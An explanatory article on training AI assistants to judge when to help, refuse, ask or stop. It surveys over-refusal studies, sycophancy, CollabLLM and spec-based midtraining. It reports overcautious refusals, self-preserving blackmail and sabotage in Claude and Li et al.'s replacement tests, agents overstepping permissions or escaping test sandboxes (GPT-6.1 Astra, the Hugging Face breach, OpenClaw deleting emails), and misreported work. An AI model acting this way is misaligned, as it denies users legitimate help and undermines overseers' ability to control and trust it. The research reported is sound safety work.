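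At least in the advice experiments, kind wording can be separated from bad advice. Cinoo Lee, one of the *Science* study's researchers, says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that the team made the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same, and it "made no difference". People were affected by whether the model endorsed their actions. In the preprint's first experiment, a friendlier style also did not change how strongly participants believed they were in the right. A warm assistant that tells a user they owe someone an apology should therefore do less harm than a cold one that says they don't.

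Training a model to be both warm and accurate is harder, because it does not learn to contradict someone kindly from warm replies to users who are already right. A sad user who believes the Earth is flat, for example, needs both sympathy and a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they did not test either method.

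*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports mixed results from attempts to train models to be both empathetic and truthful. Training a model to adapt its tone to the task gave better results on honesty and sycophancy, while training it directly for warmth increased empathy more consistently. Neither method was best on every task. Preference training centred on empathy made models more empathetic, but also worse at recalling facts and less honest about what they believed. The paper concludes that the effect of warmth depends on the model, the task and the training method, but no method it tested produced both empathy and truthfulness in every case.

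Instructions can help a little. Stanford University reports that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical, probably for the same reason that opening with "Sure" makes it more compliant. But *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) found that prompting alone does not reliably eliminate sycophancy.

The most widely quoted rates are out of date. Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, the newest of which was GPT-5, and the models in the warmth experiment date from 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since pointed to work on reducing sycophancy, so the assistants of late 2026 may do better than the 49% figure suggests. But some 2026 models still had the fault. Kimi-K2.6, for example, sometimes withdrew safe advice when a user insulted it.

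Measuring any improvement also requires cases where the user is right, like the paired versions of the car wash questions. The forum posts in the *Science* study include no such cases, so a model that blamed every user would score perfectly on them. Training against sycophancy could produce such a model, much as Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims.

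## Why is it hard to teach an assistant when to help, refuse, ask or stop?

Whether an assistant should contradict a user, refuse a request, ask a question or stop halfway through a task depends on the conversation. To choose well, it has to weigh how likely it is to be mistaken against how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Two people called Sam

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Sam the contract." The address book contains two Sams, a client who is expecting a contract and a supplier who should not see its prices. Judging by the user's recent messages, the assistant gives the client a probability of 0.9. Sending the contract to the supplier would cause trouble worth 50, on a scale where answering a short question costs the user 1. The assistant should ask if

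p × C > a

Here p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, C is the harm from a wrong guess and a is the inconvenience of asking. For the contract, 0.1 × 50 is 5, which is more than 1, so the assistant should ask which Sam the user means. With these values of C and a, asking is better whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. Small changes in the situation can reverse the choice.

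| Situation | p | C | p × C | a | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Ask |
| A lunch menu | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | Send |
| The contract, just after the client asked for it | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | Send |
| The contract, due in five minutes, with the user on stage | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 20 | Send |

The rule assumes, for simplicity, that a question will settle the matter and that the assistant has only two options, although it could also address a draft to the client and leave the user to send it. But even this simple rule is hard to teach by example.

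A demonstration based on the contract would contain the request, the address book and the response "Do you mean Sam the client or Sam the supplier?", but not the 0.1, the 50 or the 1. The response fits both "ask when two people share a name" and "ask before sending anything" equally well. If most of the email demonstrations contain a question, the model may learn to ask every time. If the people who wrote the demonstrations already knew which Sam was meant, they would have had no reason to ask, and the model may learn never to ask.

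Contrasting examples help, as they did with courteous and reasonable requests. The contract and the lunch menu differ only in how much harm a mistake would do, so demonstrating both would show the model that the amount of harm matters. The model would still have to estimate the harm and the probability of a mistake in each new case. An overconfident assistant that puts the chance of a mistake at 1% when it is really 10% will send the contract, even if it has learned the rule. It may also misjudge the harm, since models do not reliably apply everyday knowledge, such as why a supplier should not see a client's prices.

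### Refusing harmless requests

Deciding whether to refuse is similarly uncertain, because a request rarely shows why someone is making it. Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and many of those requests contain words such as "bomb" or "kill". A model can then learn to react to the words instead of the meaning. *XSTest* (2023) tested models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and found that several leading models of the time refused them much too often. One version of Llama 2 dismissed questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack as "not meaningful", while another version answered them readily. The paper attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words. Changing a model's standing instructions altered how often it refused, but not consistently enough to make it both safe and helpful.

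Refusal training can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model answers a dangerous request because it sounds innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. One sounded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. The details were equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to judge the user's apparent intent.

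Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to judge the safety of their own answer instead. A model can then answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details (a "safe completion"), or decline with a reason and suggest something else. OpenAI also changed the policy behind the training, which had ruled out requests for instructions for wrongdoing. It now rules out answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may describe in general terms how car thieves work. The model should still refuse a user who openly states an intention to do harm.

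The training starts with demonstrations of the three kinds of response. In the next stage, each response earns a reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, the answers to the firework question might compare like this:

| Response | h | s | r |
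|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General advice and where to find safety standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. If it added them, the complete instructions would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which is almost the same. Multiplication also rewards the model for finding a better response than a bare refusal. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures for the firework question, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the equipment's supplier.

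To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those two models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers read pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, chosen because they related to illegal activity. The reviewers rated the safety of each response and said which was more helpful, or called it a tie.

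| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, a grader model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

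These results are better evidence that a partial answer beats a bare refusal than that the method prevents needless refusals. In a larger test with automatic grading, the controlled version's helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless ones, the kind *XSTest* was about. The scale gave a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model that added advice to its refusals would score higher even if it refused just as often. The safe-completion version also did slightly worse on safety for malicious prompts about illegal activity. Later research has continued to work on the wording of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to add explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing the decision to refuse.

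OpenAI still tests its models for safe completions, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes a separate category for models that use tools. According to the Polish site Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, tests of the GPT-6.2 version that reached ChatGPT in November 2026 showed a slight rise in unnecessary refusals of legitimate requests, measured on difficult prompts. The article gives no rate, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. The same model resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than before. A developer who trains a model to refuse more disguised requests should expect it to refuse some legitimate ones too.

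### Why ratings favour an answer over a question

A rater who sees only an assistant's first reply can undervalue a clarifying question, because the benefit of asking comes later in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a speech for Priya's leaving party. One reply is a complete speech, and another asks how the user knows Priya and whether the speech should be funny. The rater will often prefer the complete speech. If the speech is rated 0.6 and the questions 0.2, preference training makes the assistant less likely to ask. But a user who gets a generic speech may spend three more messages correcting it and end up with one worth 0.7, while a user who answers the questions gets one worth 0.9 in the next reply.

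Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to reward a reply for where the whole conversation ends up. After each candidate reply, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. It had a goal in mind, such as a particular article, that the assistant could not see. The value of the reply was the average score of these simulated conversations, where

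score = success at the task − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The middle term penalises the assistant for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another model judged engagement. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between the quality of the results and the amount of computation the simulation needed.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that put everything in lower case and removed common words, without asking whether the user wanted this. The simulated user objected, but the final program was still wrong. CollabLLM asked about these choices first, then produced a program that passed every test. A judge that looked only at the helpfulness of the first reply rated the immediate program higher. A reward based only on whether the first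 reply solved the task gave both replies zero, because the untrained model's program was wrong and CollabLLM had not written one yet. When the replies were scored using simulated conversations, the question scored clearly higher.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way and compared it with the original and a version instructed to ask questions. The table gives results for their version that learned from new simulations generated during training.

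| Task | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the user's goal | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

On average, task performance was 18.5% higher than with the better of the two alternatives. Because the scores were low, this gain amounts to between 1.8 and 4 points. "Interactivity" rose much more, from the original model's 46 out of 100 to 92 on the document task, but training had directly rewarded engagement, so the high score is less surprising.

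It is easier to train an assistant to ask more questions than to teach it when to ask. After training on programming, CollabLLM was tested on reading questions, some clear and some ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked needless questions about the clear ones, answering only 72.3% of them directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o and 90.4% for the Llama model it was trained from.

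As with the two Sams, whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to fail to ask compared with asking needlessly. For every 100 ambiguous questions from users, CollabLLM asks about 37 more useful clarifying questions than GPT-4o. For every 100 clear ones, it asks about 23 more needless clarifying questions. If half of users' questions are ambiguous, CollabLLM's habit is better as long as failing to ask is at least 0.6 times as bad as asking needlessly. If only one in ten is ambiguous, failing to ask has to be about 5.6 times as bad. The amount of asking that is best for drafting legal documents could therefore be a nuisance in a program that answers trivia.

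People who used CollabLLM mostly liked it. In an experiment, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model or a version instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the version instructed to ask questions. One participant said that version "asked me the same questions over and over", and another complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But CollabLLM sometimes asked people to repeat information they had already given.

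The method depends on the simulated user noticing when something has gone wrong. A bad program fails its tests within a turn or two, but a contract sent to the wrong Sam may go unnoticed until the supplier mentions the prices a week later. A simulation that ends before then would reward the assistant for guessing.

### Stopping at the limits of permission

An agent is an assistant that can act through tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a company's files. Its mistakes matter more, because a user can ignore a bad sentence but may not be able to recover a deleted file. Errors can also build up over a long task, and good conduct learned in conversation may not carry over to tool use. When an agent meets an obstacle, it must decide whether to work around it, ask for permission or give up.

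On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for long tasks with little supervision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately report what it had and had not done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

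The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the *Journal* it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Lazy and overreaching agents both misjudge when to stop, and training against laziness alone could easily produce overreach.

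Suppose, using invented numbers, that training gives an agent a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping to ask, and that the agent can finish only by using an account it has no permission to use. If the grader catches this 10% of the time and gives −5 instead of 1, the average reward for overreaching is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so training favours it. If the grader catches it 20% of the time, the average falls to −0.2 and training favours stopping to ask. Hiding what it did would also lower the agent's chance of getting caught, which may be why overreach and inaccurate reports can appear together. This is only a possible explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, because OpenAI had not identified their cause when it shelved the model.

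In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint. The two tests posed different situations. A model may learn to respect limits in tasks that resemble a known incident without learning to respect them in general, much as models that solved the original Alice problem failed on a close variant.

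During training on 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training only after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

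OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to the safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including those with long tasks that use tools, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI therefore seems to have undone much of the deterioration in GPT-6.1 Astra without making the model's reports more honest than its predecessor's. A user who is told that a task is complete, but not that one step failed, can't sensibly decide what to do next.

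### An agent that lost its instructions

Agents can also overstep because of faults in the software around the model. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

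Yue's explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is that her real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches that limit, an agent program replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue says the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, the main fault was in the program and not in the model's training, because training a model to obey can't help it follow an instruction it no longer has.

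Part of the case is still unexplained. Yue had earlier removed all the instructions to be proactive that she could find, and she wondered whether she had missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that she also told the agent several times to stop. Those messages were new, so compaction of older text does not easily explain why they had no effect. The program may not have passed them to the model while it was working, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The public accounts all rest on Yue's posts, although she had a good view of what happened and little reason to invent an embarrassing story about herself.

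Training may have played a smaller part. An assistant with good judgement would hesitate to delete hundreds of someone's emails even without an instruction to wait. If each email had a 1% chance of being important, and losing an important one were 50 times as bad as asking the user a question, then deleting 200 emails would do 100 times as much expected harm as asking once about the whole batch.

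A developer can reduce the harm without improving the model's judgement. The email program itself can block every deletion until the user presses a button, and compaction cannot erase that rule. Confirming every small action would be tiresome, so this suits the few that are hard to reverse. The developer can also make mistakes easier to undo. If "delete" moves messages to a folder where they stay for 30 days, or "send" waits a minute before the message leaves, a wrong guess that the user notices in time might do 2 units of harm instead of 50. With a 10% chance of a mistake, the expected harm falls from 5 units to 0.2, and the assistant can reasonably act without asking.

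## Does teaching the reasons work better than showing examples?

A developer could add the reason missing from the example about the two Sams, which is that the supplier should not see the client's prices and nobody can take back an email once the supplier has read it. A model that had learned this reason might work out that it can send the lunch menu without asking.

Developers already write such explanations in model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Researchers have recently begun training models on the explanations themselves and measuring the effect.

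### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Care, the value closest to politeness, means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

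The Spec also keeps an order of authority, called the chain of command. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Following a user's intent takes more than literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once asked for predictable hours, provided it states this assumption and lets the user correct it.

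OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules, arguing that the right style depends on the user's preferences, language and culture. It kept objectivity as the default. Users may ask for a one-sided answer, but the model should not give one just because they seem likely to want one.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it does impose. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on helping anyone build biological weapons, because Anthropic thinks predictability matters more there than getting every case right. It also worries that a model can learn the wrong lesson from a rule applied where it makes no sense. If Claude had to recommend professional help whenever a user mentioned feelings, even when this was no use, it might learn that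 it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

The two companies have moved closer together, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes OpenAI's change as an echo of Anthropic's approach. But the change may be smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples every consideration points to the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model can learn from them what OpenAI wants in a hard case. The hundred agreeable conversations had the same weakness.

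### Turning a document into training data

Publishing a specification does not change a model. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between what developers promise in their specifications and how their models behave, and gives the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is looking for training methods that would help.

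In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Developers can also put the principles in a model's standing instructions while it writes answers, then train on the answers without the instructions, so that the model learns to behave the same way when they are absent. Both methods use the principles to produce better examples, so the model is trained on the reasons for the principles only if the answers include them.

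A newer method is to train the model on text about the principles. A language model writes thousands of memos, blog posts, research reports and case studies that discuss the specification. The developer then trains the model on these "synthetic documents" as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

### The cheese experiment

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used such documents in an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their first experiment tested whether an explanation could determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

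The examples were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The team wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by American values. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

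The copy trained on documents about affordability favoured cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the documents and the conversations could each contribute. Suppose that after training on documents about affordability, a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to an Assistant who likes affordable things, 0.02 to one who likes American things, and 0.68 to one with neither preference. It is then trained on ten conversations in which the Assistant chooses cream cheese over Brie. An Assistant with either preference would make each choice with probability 0.9, and one with neither would make it with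 probability 0.5.

| Assistant | After the documents | After ten conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Likes affordable things | 30% | 93% |
| Likes American things | 2% | 6% |
| No such preference | 68% | under 1% |

The documents had set the odds between the two values at 15 to 1. The conversations nearly rule out the Assistant with no preference, but they leave those odds unchanged.

The wording of the documents matters too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. It was not enough for both to appear in the same training data.

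### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on more serious conduct. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The specification about self-preservation explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, with no email or tools.

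For comparison, the team skipped the documents and fine-tuned other copies on conversations that included written reasoning. This follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

| Model | Starting rate | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
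|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these results. Training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also did better than the comparison method on both models.

The advantage partly depends on how many examples the developer has. The team varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models that had read the documents needed about 40 to 60 times fewer plain examples to reach the same result. When the examples included reasoning, Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer. These savings do not count the documents themselves. With enough examples, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them.

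The specification also discussed the same temptation that the test presents. Although the examples had a very different format from the test, the documents covered a similar subject, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a temptation its specification never discusses. Li and colleagues studied only this type of misconduct and did not check whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that large developers use heavily.

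When the researchers presented *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, readers also worried that a model that already has a sense of itself might take the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and pretend to fit it. One of the researchers replied that the method is normally used before a model learns that it is an assistant, although the team had used finished chat models for the replacement tests. They accepted that a capable enough model might later work out that the documents were synthetic.

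### Rules, reasons and sub-rules

McDowell doubted that any list of rules could capture good conduct, which suggests that reasons should carry over to new cases better than rules do. But it is also plausible that values are too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation, in which case a developer should write more detailed rules.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third split each rule into many sub-rules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for all three. Adding reasons and adding sub-rules both reduced harmful actions in the replacement tests.

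The clearest difference between them was in how models misused the rules. A model trained on bare rules sometimes used a safety rule to justify doing harm. For example, it might treat its own deletion as an irreversible action of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. The table shows how often this happened.

| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
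| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A model that knows the rule on irreversible actions exists to protect people can less easily apply that rule to itself. But sub-rules also helped, so the experiment does not support replacing rules with statements of value. According to The Decoder, concrete guidance also did better than broad principles such as behaving like an ethical human. The best specification in these tests combined specific instructions with the reasons for them.

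### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic studied this question because, in tests during 2025, its Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for a remedy, mostly by experimenting on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

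The researchers first tried demonstrations. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios closely resembling the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then gave the model extra instructions for writing the responses, telling it to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant in these responses still made the right decision, but it was more likely to explain why. In one response, an agent could have altered the performance data that would decide its future. It noted that this would be falsifying records, then planned to finish its assigned work and object to the unfair measure through the proper channels. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

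| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Good decisions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good decisions with better reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset is the most interesting of these because it looks least like the tests. In it, a user must decide whether to pursue a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant's only role is to give thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the larger one, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of conduct.

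That assessment matters because training on scenarios like the tests can improve the test score without improving behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

#### Was it the reasons?

Claude produced the advice dataset in several steps, and Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of leaving some out. Skipping the step in which Claude improved the users' questions raised misconduct to only 2%, a rise within the margin of error. In the last step, Claude reread each conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the model's starting rate.

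Nearly all the benefit of the advice about ethical dilemmas therefore depended on the quality of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the good answers taught ethical reasoning. That is plausible, but the rewriting may also have changed other things, such as the decisions Claude recommended and how carefully it treated the user. To isolate the effect of the reasons, a researcher would have to keep the recommendations the same and remove only the explanations. The comparison between 15% and 3% comes closer to this, since both sets show good decisions, but the extra instructions may still have changed more than the reasoning.

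#### Why conversation had not been enough

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the original fault. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, but concluded instead that the safety training had a gap. Almost all of it was conversations in which the assistant had no tools. That training had worked for models that people mostly talked to, but it did not carry over to an agent with access to a company's email.

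They theorise that a model without relevant training falls back on what it learned from pretraining text, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go, with an AI that turns on its makers. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the persona selection model. Training on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

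The team also added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were useless for the task, yet the model's behaviour in the tests improved slightly faster during training.

The advice dataset also consists of conversations without tools, so a lack of tools in the training data cannot be the whole reason the earlier safety training failed to carry over. The content of the conversations must matter as well, and few users of a chat assistant ask whether they should deceive their employer for a good cause.

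### Results from other companies

Anthropic's researchers wrote the training data, chose the tests and reported the results. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* is the nearest thing to an independent check. In it, a Google DeepMind research team adapted both of Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on documents that describe Gemini as having certain good traits, then on conversations in which Gemini shows those traits.

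The conversations improved the model's behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, including one in which the model played a therapist whose client kept pressing it to confirm a delusion. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the effect of the conversations. But the team needed many weeks to get any benefit from documents, and earlier attempts had badly damaged the model's other abilities. They conclude that training on documents can work but is quite difficult. If a developer has time for only one of the two, these results favour well-written examples.

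The same team saw an assistant learn to ask for clarification too often, as the email demonstrations might have taught it to do. They wrote sensible training conversations in which the model asked users to clarify unclear requests, and the trained model began asking all the time, even when the user's question was "What is 1+1?" They now have a language model search the data for overused patterns before training. They also suspect, but have not tested, that documents work better when they explain how to weigh a trait against others and when not to act on it.

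OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), its researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that face a choice and behave well. Another copy was trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. The documents included the AI's reasons for its choice. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected. In more realistic tests with tools, the copies' average scores did not differ significantly, and on some tests the copy trained on bad behaviour did better.

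The OpenAI result does not directly contradict Li and colleagues' findings. OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs in general, not based on a specification, and the researchers gave the model no safety training afterwards. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents also did much less when no training on examples followed. The OpenAI result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's success with stories. One difference is the reinforcement learning that came next, which at OpenAI covered mathematics, coding and question answering. When Kutasov and colleagues checked that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, they used training environments that themselves rewarded harmless conduct. A long course of training on unrelated tasks might therefore still reduce the benefit.

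### Open Character Training

Most experiments on character come from companies that sell assistants. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method that anyone can repeat, along with the code, data and trained models. The four researchers came from the University of Cambridge, the research programme MATS, the Allen Institute for AI and Anthropic, so the work has some ties to the industry, but it does not concern any company's product.

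Researchers gave three small models eleven characters, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. Each character started as a constitution of about ten first-person sentences. For example, one sentence was about using gentle teasing to keep a conversation friendly.

Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model answered a set of requests with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered them without it. Maiya and colleagues then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 answers to requests about itself, such as one for a long biography covering its beliefs and values, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. They fine-tuned it on this text, hoping to fill in details that the constitution's ten sentences leave out.

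#### Measuring character by choices

Asking a model what it is like is unreliable, because its description may not match its behaviour. Maiya and colleagues had it choose instead. They offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model read the reply and judged which trait it showed. After 25,000 such replies, they gave each trait an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players:

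P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two traits. If one trait is rated 200 points above another, the model chooses it about 76% of the time. Apart from the scale, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use.

Before training, the three models ranked the traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. This rose to 0.87 after training on the loving character. Traits that conflicted with a character fell in the rankings, even though the constitutions described only the desired conduct. A character meant to promote human flourishing was less sycophantic than the loving one, which was gentler and more contemplative. Such measurements could help a developer who wants kindness without flattery to adjust the wording of a constitution.

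#### Did the character last?

To test whether the characters were more than an act, the team told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their true selves. Models given a character only through instructions often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models usually stayed in character. In a harder test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model had to continue when the user wrote "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to recognise the character. It scored between 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages of training, where 1 is perfect, and between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage alone.

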